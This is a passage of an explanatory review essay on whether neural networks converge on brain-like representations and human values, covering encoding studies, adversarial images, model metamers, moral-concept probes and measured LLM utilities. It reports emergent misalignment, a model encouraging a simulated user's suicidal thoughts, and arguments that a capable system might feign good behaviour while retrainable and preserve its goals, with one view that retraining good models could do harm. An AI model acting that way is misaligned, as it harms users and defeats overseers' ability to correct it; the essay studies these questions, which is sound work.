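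Other recent tests also found little benefit from size beyond a few billion weights. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights predict fMRI responses about as well as larger ones. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no systematic improvement between about 7 and 14 billion weights in three model families. Size may matter more for the order of processing. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* compared 17 language models with brain responses to 10 hours of an audiobook. It reports that early layers match early brain responses and deep layers match later ones, but that this ordering depends on the model's size and how much context it receives.

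Larger vision networks also have longer vectors, which may explain the small effect of size that Raugel and colleagues found. On present evidence, training makes a network more like the brain, but it is doubtful that further scaling does.

### A shared geometry across eight people

Computing an encoding score requires pairing each brain response with the network's activations for the same stimulus. Jha and colleagues' vec2vec translates between text models without such pairs. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tried a similar approach with human brain responses in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*.

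The researchers used fMRI recordings of eight volunteers, each of whom had viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. For each person, they trained an encoder to turn recordings into short vectors that were similar for repeated viewings of the same photograph. No photograph was used to train more than one person's encoder. The researchers then looked for a rotation that would map one person's vectors onto another's. They grouped each person's vectors into clusters, matched the clusters by the distances between them, and refined the match step by step. Finally, they adjusted all the rotations to map everyone's vectors into one common space.

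The test used 515 photographs that all the participants had seen but that were not used in training. For a given response from one person, the nearest response from another person was to the same photograph 82 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Rotations fitted on paired responses reached 88 per cent, so the geometry alone was enough to recover most of the correspondence between two people.

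Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also mapped four artificial networks into the same brain vectors, using paired data. With ridge regression, the best network's mapping identified the right photograph 51 per cent of the time, but no network exceeded 29 per cent when the map was limited to roughly a rotation. The networks contain much of the information in the brain vectors but arrange it differently. The comparison puts the networks at somewhat of a disadvantage because it used only their last layers, and middle layers usually match the brain better, at least in language models. All the brain vectors came from encoders with the same design and objective, which may have made the vectors more alike.

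The similarity between people is partly a homology, since the eight volunteers inherited much the same brain from common ancestors. They also grew up in the same kind of world. Their shared geometry is a useful standard for how alike two brain-like systems can be, but it provides little evidence about what an unrelated learner would learn. The agreement between brains and networks is weaker, but it is more direct evidence on that question.

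### What a good linear fit can hide

A linear fit can give a high score to a network that is organised quite unlike the brain. If a brain region responds only to whether a picture shows an animal, a network that encodes this along with a thousand other properties will predict the region perfectly, even when the difference between animals and other things accounts for a tiny part of the network's activity. The regression assigns weight only to the direction that separates animals from other things. The high scores of untrained networks show that this is a practical problem.

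One response is to reverse the fit and predict the network's dimensions from brain activity. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Muzellec and Kar, who found that some of the model dimensions that help to predict brain activity can't be recovered from it. Such a network has dimensions that the brain lacks, or at least that the recordings don't show.

Nakamura and colleagues' own method asks which parts of the brain's response a model predicts. For each of seven visual areas in each hemisphere, they used repeated recordings to find the directions $u_j$ along which responses reliably recur. The first three directions carried 89 per cent of the weight on average. The predictions from a network, or from another person's brain, span a subspace of the possible responses. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, the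 coverage of a direction is

$$\lVert Q^\top u_j\rVert^2,$$

which is 1 when the predictions include that direction fully and 0 when they miss it.

The researchers then looked at 29 pairs of networks. Each pair had one trained and one untrained network with the same architecture, and their encoding scores differed by at most 0.01, which is a tie by the usual standard. But in 23 of the pairs, coverage differed by more than it did in 90 per cent of comparisons between human brains with similarly close scores, and in 21 the trained network had the higher coverage. The objection to encoding scores is therefore right, but it does not show that the resemblance is an illusion, because coverage, a more demanding measure, detects an effect of training that the scores missed.

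Chen and Bonner's result also helps answer the objection. If the match to the brain came only from the flexibility of the regression, the dimensions that networks share would have no obvious reason to match best. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to lose their similarity to brain recordings while keeping their ability to model text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept their similarity to the brain. This suggests that the shared structure helps the models perform these tasks, although removing it may also have damaged other things.

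### Inputs that someone has searched for

All these comparisons use ordinary photographs and sentences, and their results are averages. Let $A(x)$ be 1 if a network and a person give the same answer to input $x$, and 0 otherwise. Agreement on ordinary inputs is the average $\mathbb{E}_x[A(x)]$ over some collection. Agreement under optimisation is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}A(x+\delta)\Big],$$

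which counts an input only if no small change $\delta$ can make the two disagree. The first can be close to 1 while the second is close to 0, because a search can find disagreements that are far too rare to turn up in a random sample.

An adversarial image is the result of such a search. An attacker calculates how the network's error changes with each pixel, then shifts each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the error. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), the original and altered pictures look the same to a person, but the network classified the original as a panda with 58 per cent confidence and the altered one as a gibbon with 99 per cent.

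Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a network scores an image $x$ by the sum $w^\top x$. If the attacker changes each pixel value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score rises by

$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Every pixel value adds to the effect of the deliberate change, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of values, $d$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their effect grows only with $\sqrt d$. A typical colour image for a classifier has about 150,000 values, so the deliberate change can be nearly 400 times as effective as random noise. Real networks are not linear, but for small changes to the image they are often close enough to linear for the argument to work.

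This explains why one network is vulnerable, but not why the same image often fools others. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports that many adversarial images made for one network also fooled networks with different architectures or networks trained on a separate part of the data. This should rarely happen if each network's errors were accidents of its own training run.

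Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks share features which really do predict the label but which people do not use. In a task with two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. It is robust if it still does so after the worst small change:

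$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A faint texture that is slightly more common in pictures of cats could be useful without being robust. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for relying on that texture.

Their experiment used small photographs in ten classes. They altered each one almost invisibly until a trained network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63 per cent of them correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Since the visible content of the training pictures was unrelated to their labels, the network must have learned from the nearly invisible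 changes, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next class, so relying on visible content would give the wrong answer for every test picture. The network still got 44 per cent right. As the explanation predicts, adversarial images from another network most often fooled the architectures that learned more from such pictures. But the explanation does not cover every case. In a published comment on the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that contain no useful features, and these did not transfer between networks.

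Transfer is therefore evidence that networks converge with each other, but not that they converge on human concepts. The networks found the same real regularities in photographs, some of which people don't appear to use. This is compatible with Chen and Bonner's finding that the dimensions networks share match the brain. The regularities people don't appear to use probably account for little of the variation in a network's activity on ordinary photographs, so they hardly affect an encoding score, but they matter once someone optimises against the network.

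People may be slightly sensitive to these features. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when neither picture showed a cat. But the effect was a small bias in a forced choice, whereas the same kind of alteration can completely change a network's answer.

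### Pictures that match only for the network

An adversarial image looks unchanged to people but changes the network's response. Researchers can also search for the opposite, an image that looks entirely different from another to people but produces an equivalent response in the network. Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they differ physically but look the same, as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green do. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to networks in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

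They take a natural picture $x$ and record the network's activations $h(x)$ at some layer. They then start from random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to reduce

$$\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert^2$$

until the activations nearly match. Everything the network computes after that layer is then nearly the same for both pictures, including the label. If the network ignored the same differences as people do, a person should recognise $x'$ as the same kind of thing.

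People could usually recognise the metamers generated from early layers. Those from late layers were often completely unrecognisable and resembled noise or meaningless patterns. This held for both vision and hearing, and for networks trained with and without labels. It shows that the networks had learned to ignore differences that people rely on.

Most metamers were also unrecognisable to other networks, and those that other networks could recognise tended to be recognisable to people as well. What a network treats as irrelevant thus seems to depend partly on its particular architecture and training. Adversarial images that transfer, by contrast, reveal that networks in general share many of the predictive features they use.

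Feather and colleagues also compared the networks on standard tests of similarity to the brain. A network's score did not predict how recognisable its metamers were. This is a serious limitation of brain comparisons, because a network can predict brain responses to natural pictures well and still respond to noise as it does to a picture of a dog. The tests miss this because they use natural pictures, which include nothing like the metamers.

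### Training for more human-like errors

Some of these differences depend on how developers train a network. In adversarial training, they find the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, then teach the network to classify the changed picture correctly. This makes the network rely less on features that small changes can reverse. Feather and colleagues found that it also made metamers more recognisable to people, though many of those generated from late layers remained unrecognisable.

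Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, tried to get a similar result by changing the classifier's input. They gave it several copies of each picture at once, from full resolution down to a few pixels across, with random noise and small shifts added. They also combined predictions from several of the network's layers. A change to the picture has to work at every scale to alter the answer, and a faint pattern of single pixels disappears in the coarse copies.

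Attacks on these classifiers produced changes that people could understand. The search turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white of the cloud to serve as snow. It turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making the animal green and giving it spikes. The same search on an ordinary classifier would have produced what looks like noise. The classifier's representation of a mountain had apparently become closer to a person's, although it had learned from the same sort of photographs as an ordinary classifier.

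The improvement was smaller than it first appeared. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported high accuracy under attack, but Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that the random noise and the way of combining predictions had weakened the attacks by hiding the directions in which the classifier was vulnerable. Attacks adapted to the design reduced accuracy from 62 to 11 per cent on a dataset with ten classes and from 48 to 14 per cent on one with a hundred. Small changes to the input could therefore still make most of the classifier's answers wrong, even if the first changes that a search found looked meaningful.

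The classifiers show that how human-like a network's concepts are can depend on its design. Networks trained on the same kind of data, with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, can make very different errors under attack, and some of these errors look more meaningful to people than others. But each error is the result of one particular search, so even if it looks meaningful, a stronger search might still find a stranger one. The same caution applies to concepts such as honesty, where a developer's own training may act as the search.

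## Representing human values and holding them

A system can have an accurate concept of honesty without being honest. Suppose a text predictor is given a story in which a shopkeeper hands a customer too much change. If the story has described the customer as kind, a good predictor will assign a high probability to her returning the money. If it has described her as someone who enjoys getting others into trouble, the same predictor will expect her to keep it. Both predictions use the same knowledge, such as that the shopkeeper may have to make up the loss, and the predictor needn't be kind or cruel to make them.

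Suppose an engineer connects the network to a robot that always does what the network predicts a kind person would do. The robot acts on something like a preference for kindness. If the engineer changes "kind" to "cruel" in the robot's program, the robot will do what the network predicts a cruel person would do. The network's weights stay the same, so a probe for kindness would work equally well before and after the change.

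### Many characters and one default

A text predictor has to model many characters because the next word often depends on who is writing. Let $c$ stand for the characters who might have written the text so far. The probability of the next token is then

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_c p(c\mid x_{<t})\;p(x_t\mid c,\,x_{<t}).$$

Suppose a forum comment has an 80 per cent chance of coming from a sincere writer and a 20 per cent chance of coming from a sarcastic one. If the sincere writer would use the word "brilliant" next with probability 0.1 and the sarcastic writer with probability 0.6, the correct probability for the word is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. If the word appears, the chance that the writer is sarcastic rises to 60 per cent. A real network need not calculate this sum explicitly, but one that cannot tell the two writers apart will have a higher loss.

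Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly makes the model more likely to play one character, the Assistant, and refines that character. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also expresses a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same code did not have this effect when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it was then only a sign of obedience. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only changes how likely the model is to play each character.

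In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and found the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction ran from bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant near the consultant extreme. The roles' positions along it were very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The next two directions were less similar, and the third direction in Google's Gemma was almost unrelated to the third in the other two models. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same directions, so post-training probably did not create them.

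Post-training also tied the models only loosely to the Assistant. Conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, moved the activations away from the Assistant end of the axis. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced such behaviour.

### An argument from prediction to good behaviour

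If predictors learn what people value anyway, developers might only have to direct a system towards something it already represents. Wentworth gave an early version of this argument in *Alignment By Default*, an essay from August 2020. It needs four premises:

1. A good predictor of human text encodes what people value.
2. Different predictors encode it similarly.
3. Training can attach a system's motivation to that encoding.
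4. The attachment survives strong optimisation.

Evidence about representations can support the claims that predictors encode human values and that different predictors encode them similarly. It is only indirect evidence about whether training can make a system motivated by the values it encodes, and by itself it is almost no evidence about whether the system would stay motivated by them.

The argument requires a simple encoding of human values, such as a single direction in the activations, of the kind that image networks have for trees. A system can contain the information without encoding it in this sense. Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict all their choices, so it would contain their values, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values.

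### What predictors encode about morality

Most of the evidence concerns moral judgements, which are only part of what people value. Much of it uses moral foundations theory, which traces these judgements to distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes liberty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five in seven base models and their post-trained versions. They derived a direction for each concern from short scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every base model, all five directions separated posts about the concern from a comparison set. The separation was often weak, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer, but it shows that prediction alone can produce some encoding of moral concerns.

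An encoding can match human judgements closely and still mix morality with other things. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had people and models rate 68 sentences for both morality and grammar. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.97. But its grammar ratings also depended on morality, correlating with its moral ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. For example, it rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. Morality affected grammar ratings mainly in open models, but it also affected several closed models' estimates of what objects cost.

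*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar overlap in 14 models. It compares harms to others with the same harms to oneself, which are imprudent rather than immoral. In every model, a classifier could distinguish the two from the activations. However, the models used the same neurons for moral and other judgements, and adding one shared direction shifted judgements of every kind. A developer who tried to attach motivation to the "moral" direction might therefore attach it to approval in general.

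### How similar the encodings are

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for six moral concerns in three base models. The probes' directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.26 in the main model, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The geometry of these directions was similar in all three models, but the models came from one laboratory and learned from comparable text, so this is weak evidence that unrelated predictors would develop a similar geometry.

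Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping and attributes the observed structure to the statistics of the corpus. But the test could hardly have confirmed the prediction, because there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 0.10.

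*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared 23 models and found considerable variation in whether a model's average vectors for a virtue and the opposing vice point in opposite directions. They did in only 5 models for care and harm, and in only 2 for authority and subversion. The other models may still have been able to tell virtue from vice, because two vectors can share a large common part and still differ consistently. The models also only modestly reproduced people's sense of which acts are typical of a virtue or vice, with correlations averaging 0.37 even at the best layer.

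Post-training adds further differences. Yu and colleagues found that it strengthened the encoding of care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that even a single model can judge the same dilemma differently in different languages, and that its judgements in a language match the values of its speakers only inconsistently. So predictors of human text seem to share a coarse representation of moral concerns but differ in the details, and even what they share may come from the corpus.

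### Is goodness a natural concept?

Wentworth expected agreement because he thought human values might be natural in the sense of his natural latents, like the concept of a tree. He argued that evolution produced trees, like human values, by a messy process, yet "tree" is a useful summary of them. He treated values as a property of humans, much as branching patterns are a property of trees. In 2020 he estimated a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictors would end up with a simple encoding of human values.

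In late 2021 he drew a distinction that weakens this claim. He said the 70 per cent had been for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural concepts. He now put that at 85 per cent or more, but was less certain that human values are themselves a natural concept. The original essay refers to an encoding of the values themselves, so the higher figure is for a weaker claim than the essay's. A network could have excellent concepts of children, pain and friendship without any simple representation of how people weigh them against one another.

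AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, similarly says that any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be natural, but that parts of human values and their inputs may be. Human moral instincts probably evolved because our ancestors lived in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. That could explain why human cultures share much of their morality, but it gives no reason to expect intelligent ants to share it.

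The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, is more hopeful. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that leading models have recently grasped a natural concept of goodness rather than merely mirroring human values. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes, and admits that models often deceive their users. Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found such a concept. He says that human morality works best close to everyday experience, and that models contradict themselves when someone rephrases the question.

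Part of davidad's evidence is his own long conversations with models, and he doesn't think question-and-answer tests can measure what he has in mind. That makes his claim hard to check. We can easily tell whether a network has the concept of a tree, because people nearly always agree on what is a tree. But davidad and Alfour disagreed about how much moral weight an early abortion has. Their disagreement leaves no agreed standard for testing a model's concept of goodness, though it doesn't prove that no natural concept exists.

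### Learning values from human-like representations

Even if a network has no ready-made encoding of human values, representing the world as people do might help it learn them. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) is an early test of this idea. Its example is a hypothetical household robot that is penalized for stealing candy and should conclude that it must not steal other things either, without having to try each one.

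Their learner predicts a rating for a new action from the ratings of earlier ones:

$$\hat y = K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y,$$

where $y$ holds the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among the rated actions, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new action. Suppose stealing candy, the only rated action, scores −40, where 0 is neutral and each action has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the learner's representation gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy, the prediction is −32 and the robot will probably avoid it. If the similarity is only 0.1, the prediction is −4, and the robot may try it.

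Wynn and colleagues collected human ratings of 50 actions and human judgements of how similar the actions were. They also took similarity judgements from various language models. Each set stayed fixed while a simple learner used it to choose among 25 of the actions for up to 1,000 rounds. They then tested the learner on the other 25. Learners using more human-like similarity judgements earned higher ratings and chose fewer immoral actions in both phases. The pattern held for most of ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness, though not for how well learners predicted the difficulty of new actions. In simulations, learners did worse with similarity judgements that were sufficiently unlike human ones than with none at all.

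In a control experiment, the reward was the length of the action's description, and human similarities were no longer the best choice. Their advantage is therefore specific to learning what people judge. It also seems to matter less for chat models, which almost never chose immoral actions. Across nine of them, the correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.1, perhaps because the models had so little room to improve. The ratings in all these experiments came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

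These results make it more plausible that a shared representation would help training to instil human values. But the learner pursued high ratings because Wynn and colleagues built it to. If they had reversed the signs of the ratings, the same similarities would have helped it learn quickly to do what people condemn.

### Attaching motivation to the encoding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in 2012 with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns which systems are possible, not which ones training tends to produce, so it doesn't refute the hopeful argument. Davidad accepts that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability, but he thinks that in practice the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them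 more coherent, which would make alignment much easier.

Wentworth described one way training might attach motivation to an encoding of human values. Developers train on ratings, which are only a proxy for what people want, since raters may reward a confident answer they can't check. A network could fit the ratings by learning what people want or by learning what raters reward. If the ratings are noisy, both may fit about equally well, and the network may use the encoding of human values it already has. For this to work, the ratings must be good enough to point towards human values but too poor for the network to model the raters. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance even if the encoding exists, which puts the whole path at about 10 per cent, and he suggested perhaps half that in the long run.

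Post-training clearly changes what models do, but it is harder to show that it gives them preferences. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and had it continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. 88 per cent of the time, the model wrote the result that selected the dice problem, and 1 per cent of the time it wrote the other result. Across 50 versions with various tasks, the base model typically gave each result about an even chance. So a preference acquired in post-training seems to affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. But a general tendency to steer any text away from harmful content could have the same effect, and that would be much narrower than caring about the people who drink the water.

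### Goodness under strong optimisation

An attachment that holds in ordinary conversations might fail when a system searches through many plans for the best one. Suppose a model scores plans correctly nearly all the time, but mistakenly gives one plan in a million an absurdly high score. If the system picks the best of 100 random plans, the chance that they include such a plan is about 1 in 10,000. If it picks the best of ten million, it will almost certainly choose one of these mistakes.

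Bostrom also argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning they would help a system achieve almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to its final goals. Understanding people would also help with many goals, so a system may represent human values accurately because it needs to predict people. A capable system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while developers could still retrain it. Good behaviour and shared concepts are therefore weaker evidence of shared values in a system that can plan in this way. Preserving its goals could help a system with good values remain good, but it would equally protect values that are slightly wrong.

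*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports Davidad's view that some models are already good enough that their further reflection and improvement will more likely than not benefit humanity. *The convergent abstraction hypothesis* leaves the question more open, offering two readings of a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, which some people consider genuinely good. Training may have found a natural concept of goodness, in which case giving such models more responsibility would be safer, and retraining them towards narrower human interests might even do harm. Or the model's concept may match ours only within a narrow range. It would then agree with ours in almost every case examined so far but diverge under strong optimisation, as image classifiers fail on adversarial pictures.

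Both readings predict the same good behaviour in ordinary use, so more conversations with the model will not show which is correct. A more useful test would search for the plans that the model rates highest for goodness, then ask people to judge them. If people found the plans appalling, that would be strong evidence against the model having a natural concept of goodness. If they approved, that would be reassuring only about searches no stronger than the one in the test.

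## How far language models' measured preferences agree

Researchers measure a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether its choices form a consistent ranking. They can then compare rankings across models. These choices are closer to a model's values than its concepts are, although the model may only be predicting what an AI assistant would answer.

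### From forced choices to utilities

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which state each would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

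There are about 125,000 possible pairs, so the researchers asked only about those whose answers would be most informative. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies randomly from one question to the next. Let outcome $x$ have mean utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where

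$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$ Suppose $x$ has a mean of 0.8, $y$ has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so the model should choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(0.6)$, or about 73 per cent of the time. With variances of 2 instead, the probability would be $\Phi(0.3)$, or 62 per cent.

These utilities describe a model well only if its choices are consistent, and the fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities therefore help predict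 a model's open-ended answers as well as its choices between "A" and "B", though both are only text the model writes.

### Utilities that grow more alike

Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a vector with one number per outcome, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors. The similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They call this utility convergence, and suggest that it comes from pretraining on overlapping text.

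Similar post-training could also explain the agreement. Developers want similar things from an assistant, and the most capable models have probably had the most thorough post-training. If post-training is the cause, base models should agree less than the assistants built from them. If shared text is the cause, models pretrained on separate corpora should agree less than models with overlapping corpora, even after identical post-training. The 23 models differed in size, corpus and post-training all at once, so comparing them can't distinguish between these explanations.

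How much models agree also depends on which outcomes they are asked to compare. Almost any model that understands the descriptions will rank a pleasant gift above a disaster. As models get better at understanding, they should agree more on easy comparisons like this one, whether or not they agree on contested ones.

Larger models may also look more alike simply because their answers are less noisy. Suppose two models have exactly the same true utilities, with a variance of 1 across outcomes, and that each measurement adds an independent error with variance $v$. The measured utilities then have a covariance of 1 and a variance of $1+v$ each, so their correlation is

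$$\frac{1}{1+v}.$$

Reducing the noise from $v=1$ to $v=0.1$ raises the measured correlation from 0.5 to 0.91, even though the models agree perfectly in both cases. If the true correlation were 0.8, the same reduction would raise the measured correlation from 0.40 to 0.73.

Small models' answers are noisier. Mazeika and colleagues found that their preferences were weaker, less consistent when the framing changed, and more often cyclic, so noise probably explains part of the trend. To find out how much, one could estimate each model's utilities twice from separate sets of questions. The correlation between the two estimates gives the model's reliability $R$, and dividing the similarity of two models by $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$ removes the effect of random error. If the corrected similarity still rose with capability, noise could not fully explain the trend.

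### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

The utilities changed little when Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the question, translated it, or put unrelated text before it. But people rarely ask a model for its preferences in isolation. More often, the model has to make a choice while doing some other task.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task affects a model's measured preferences. They gave five models the same pairs of options in five contexts: answering a bare question, or writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. Over more than 1.2 million choices, the context changed the results far more than paraphrasing or random variation in sampling did.

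One experiment measured utilities for 50 outcomes. The broad ordering of categories stayed the same across contexts, but rankings within a category often changed. Exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

The way researchers calculate exchange rates helps explain why they are so unstable. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of $N$ units of a good $X$ with a curve of the form $a_X\ln N+b_X$. Two amounts are equivalent when their utilities are equal. If goods $X$ and $Y$ have the same slope $a$, this happens when

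$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y}=\exp\!\left(\frac{b_Y-b_X}{a}\right).$$

The rate depends exponentially on the utilities, so a modest change in utilities causes a large change in the rate. If a new context moves $b_Y-b_X$ by $0.9a$, the rate changes by a factor of about 2.5. One of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A change by this factor would turn ten into about four or 25. A figure like this is therefore much less dependable than the order of broad categories.

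In the other experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether choices differed between each pair of contexts, 300 tests in all. The difference was significant in 37 per cent of tests, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed significantly in 33 of its 60 tests, and those of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, in 15. So a capable model may answer a repeated question consistently and still be more sensitive to the surrounding task than a less capable one, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

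The models also shifted in the same direction. Every model ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a vlog and lower when answering the bare question, relative to its own average over the five contexts. The bare question therefore influences the rankings too, so some of the agreement researchers find with it may not carry over to other tasks. When writing a vlog, a model may be predicting what a vlogger would choose, in which case the shift reflects its predictions more than its values.

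### Which values rank highest

Studies that rank general values, such as privacy or benevolence, find that language models share a common profile, with some sharp disagreements. For *Value Portrait* (2025), Han, Choi and colleagues asked people how close various replies to everyday requests were to their own thoughts, and had them fill in a standard questionnaire about their values. Together, the answers showed which values were associated with liking each reply. When 44 language models rated the replies, they generally scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on tradition, power and achievement.

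In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served some of 16 values. They rated each value by how often models chose it over others, using a method similar to chess ratings. The leading models all ranked privacy first or second, and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, an AI that was grading only the technique of a student's essay noticed a veiled plea for help about the student's home life. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

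Chiu and colleagues suspect that models rank privacy highly because developers have similar guidelines and privacy laws are widespread. If so, the agreement would come from post-training. They also found that large and small models from the same family mostly had similar rankings, with exceptions such as Llama 4 and Gemma 3. This fits poorly with the idea that size alone makes values converge, because rankings within a family should then change as models grow.

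Measured preferences also depend on the method of measurement. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values, although it came first in their choices. The correlations between stated and revealed rankings were −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, but with so few values, neither is reliably different from zero. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, so the convergence they found may not extend to choices in realistic situations.

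### Text about AI in the pretraining corpus

Comparing finished models can't show where their preferences come from because the models differ in too many ways, so some researchers vary one stage of training at a time. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems to pretraining data and showed that such text affects a model's predictions of how an AI assistant will behave.

One model was trained without the documents that a keyword filter had flagged as being about AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9 per cent of the corpus. It chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the model trained on the full corpus. On the questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 22 and 40 per cent. Existing web text about AI thus seems to make models predict worse behaviour from an AI assistant. Because most developers draw on the same web,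 this text could also make their models' preferences more alike. But keyword filters also remove some unrelated text, and this result again comes from a single training run.

The timing of such documents seems to matter less than one might expect. Adding the ones about well-behaved AIs only in the last 10 per cent of base training produced most of the benefit, so the text a model happens to be trained on early does not necessarily fix this trait permanently.

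### What reward models inherit

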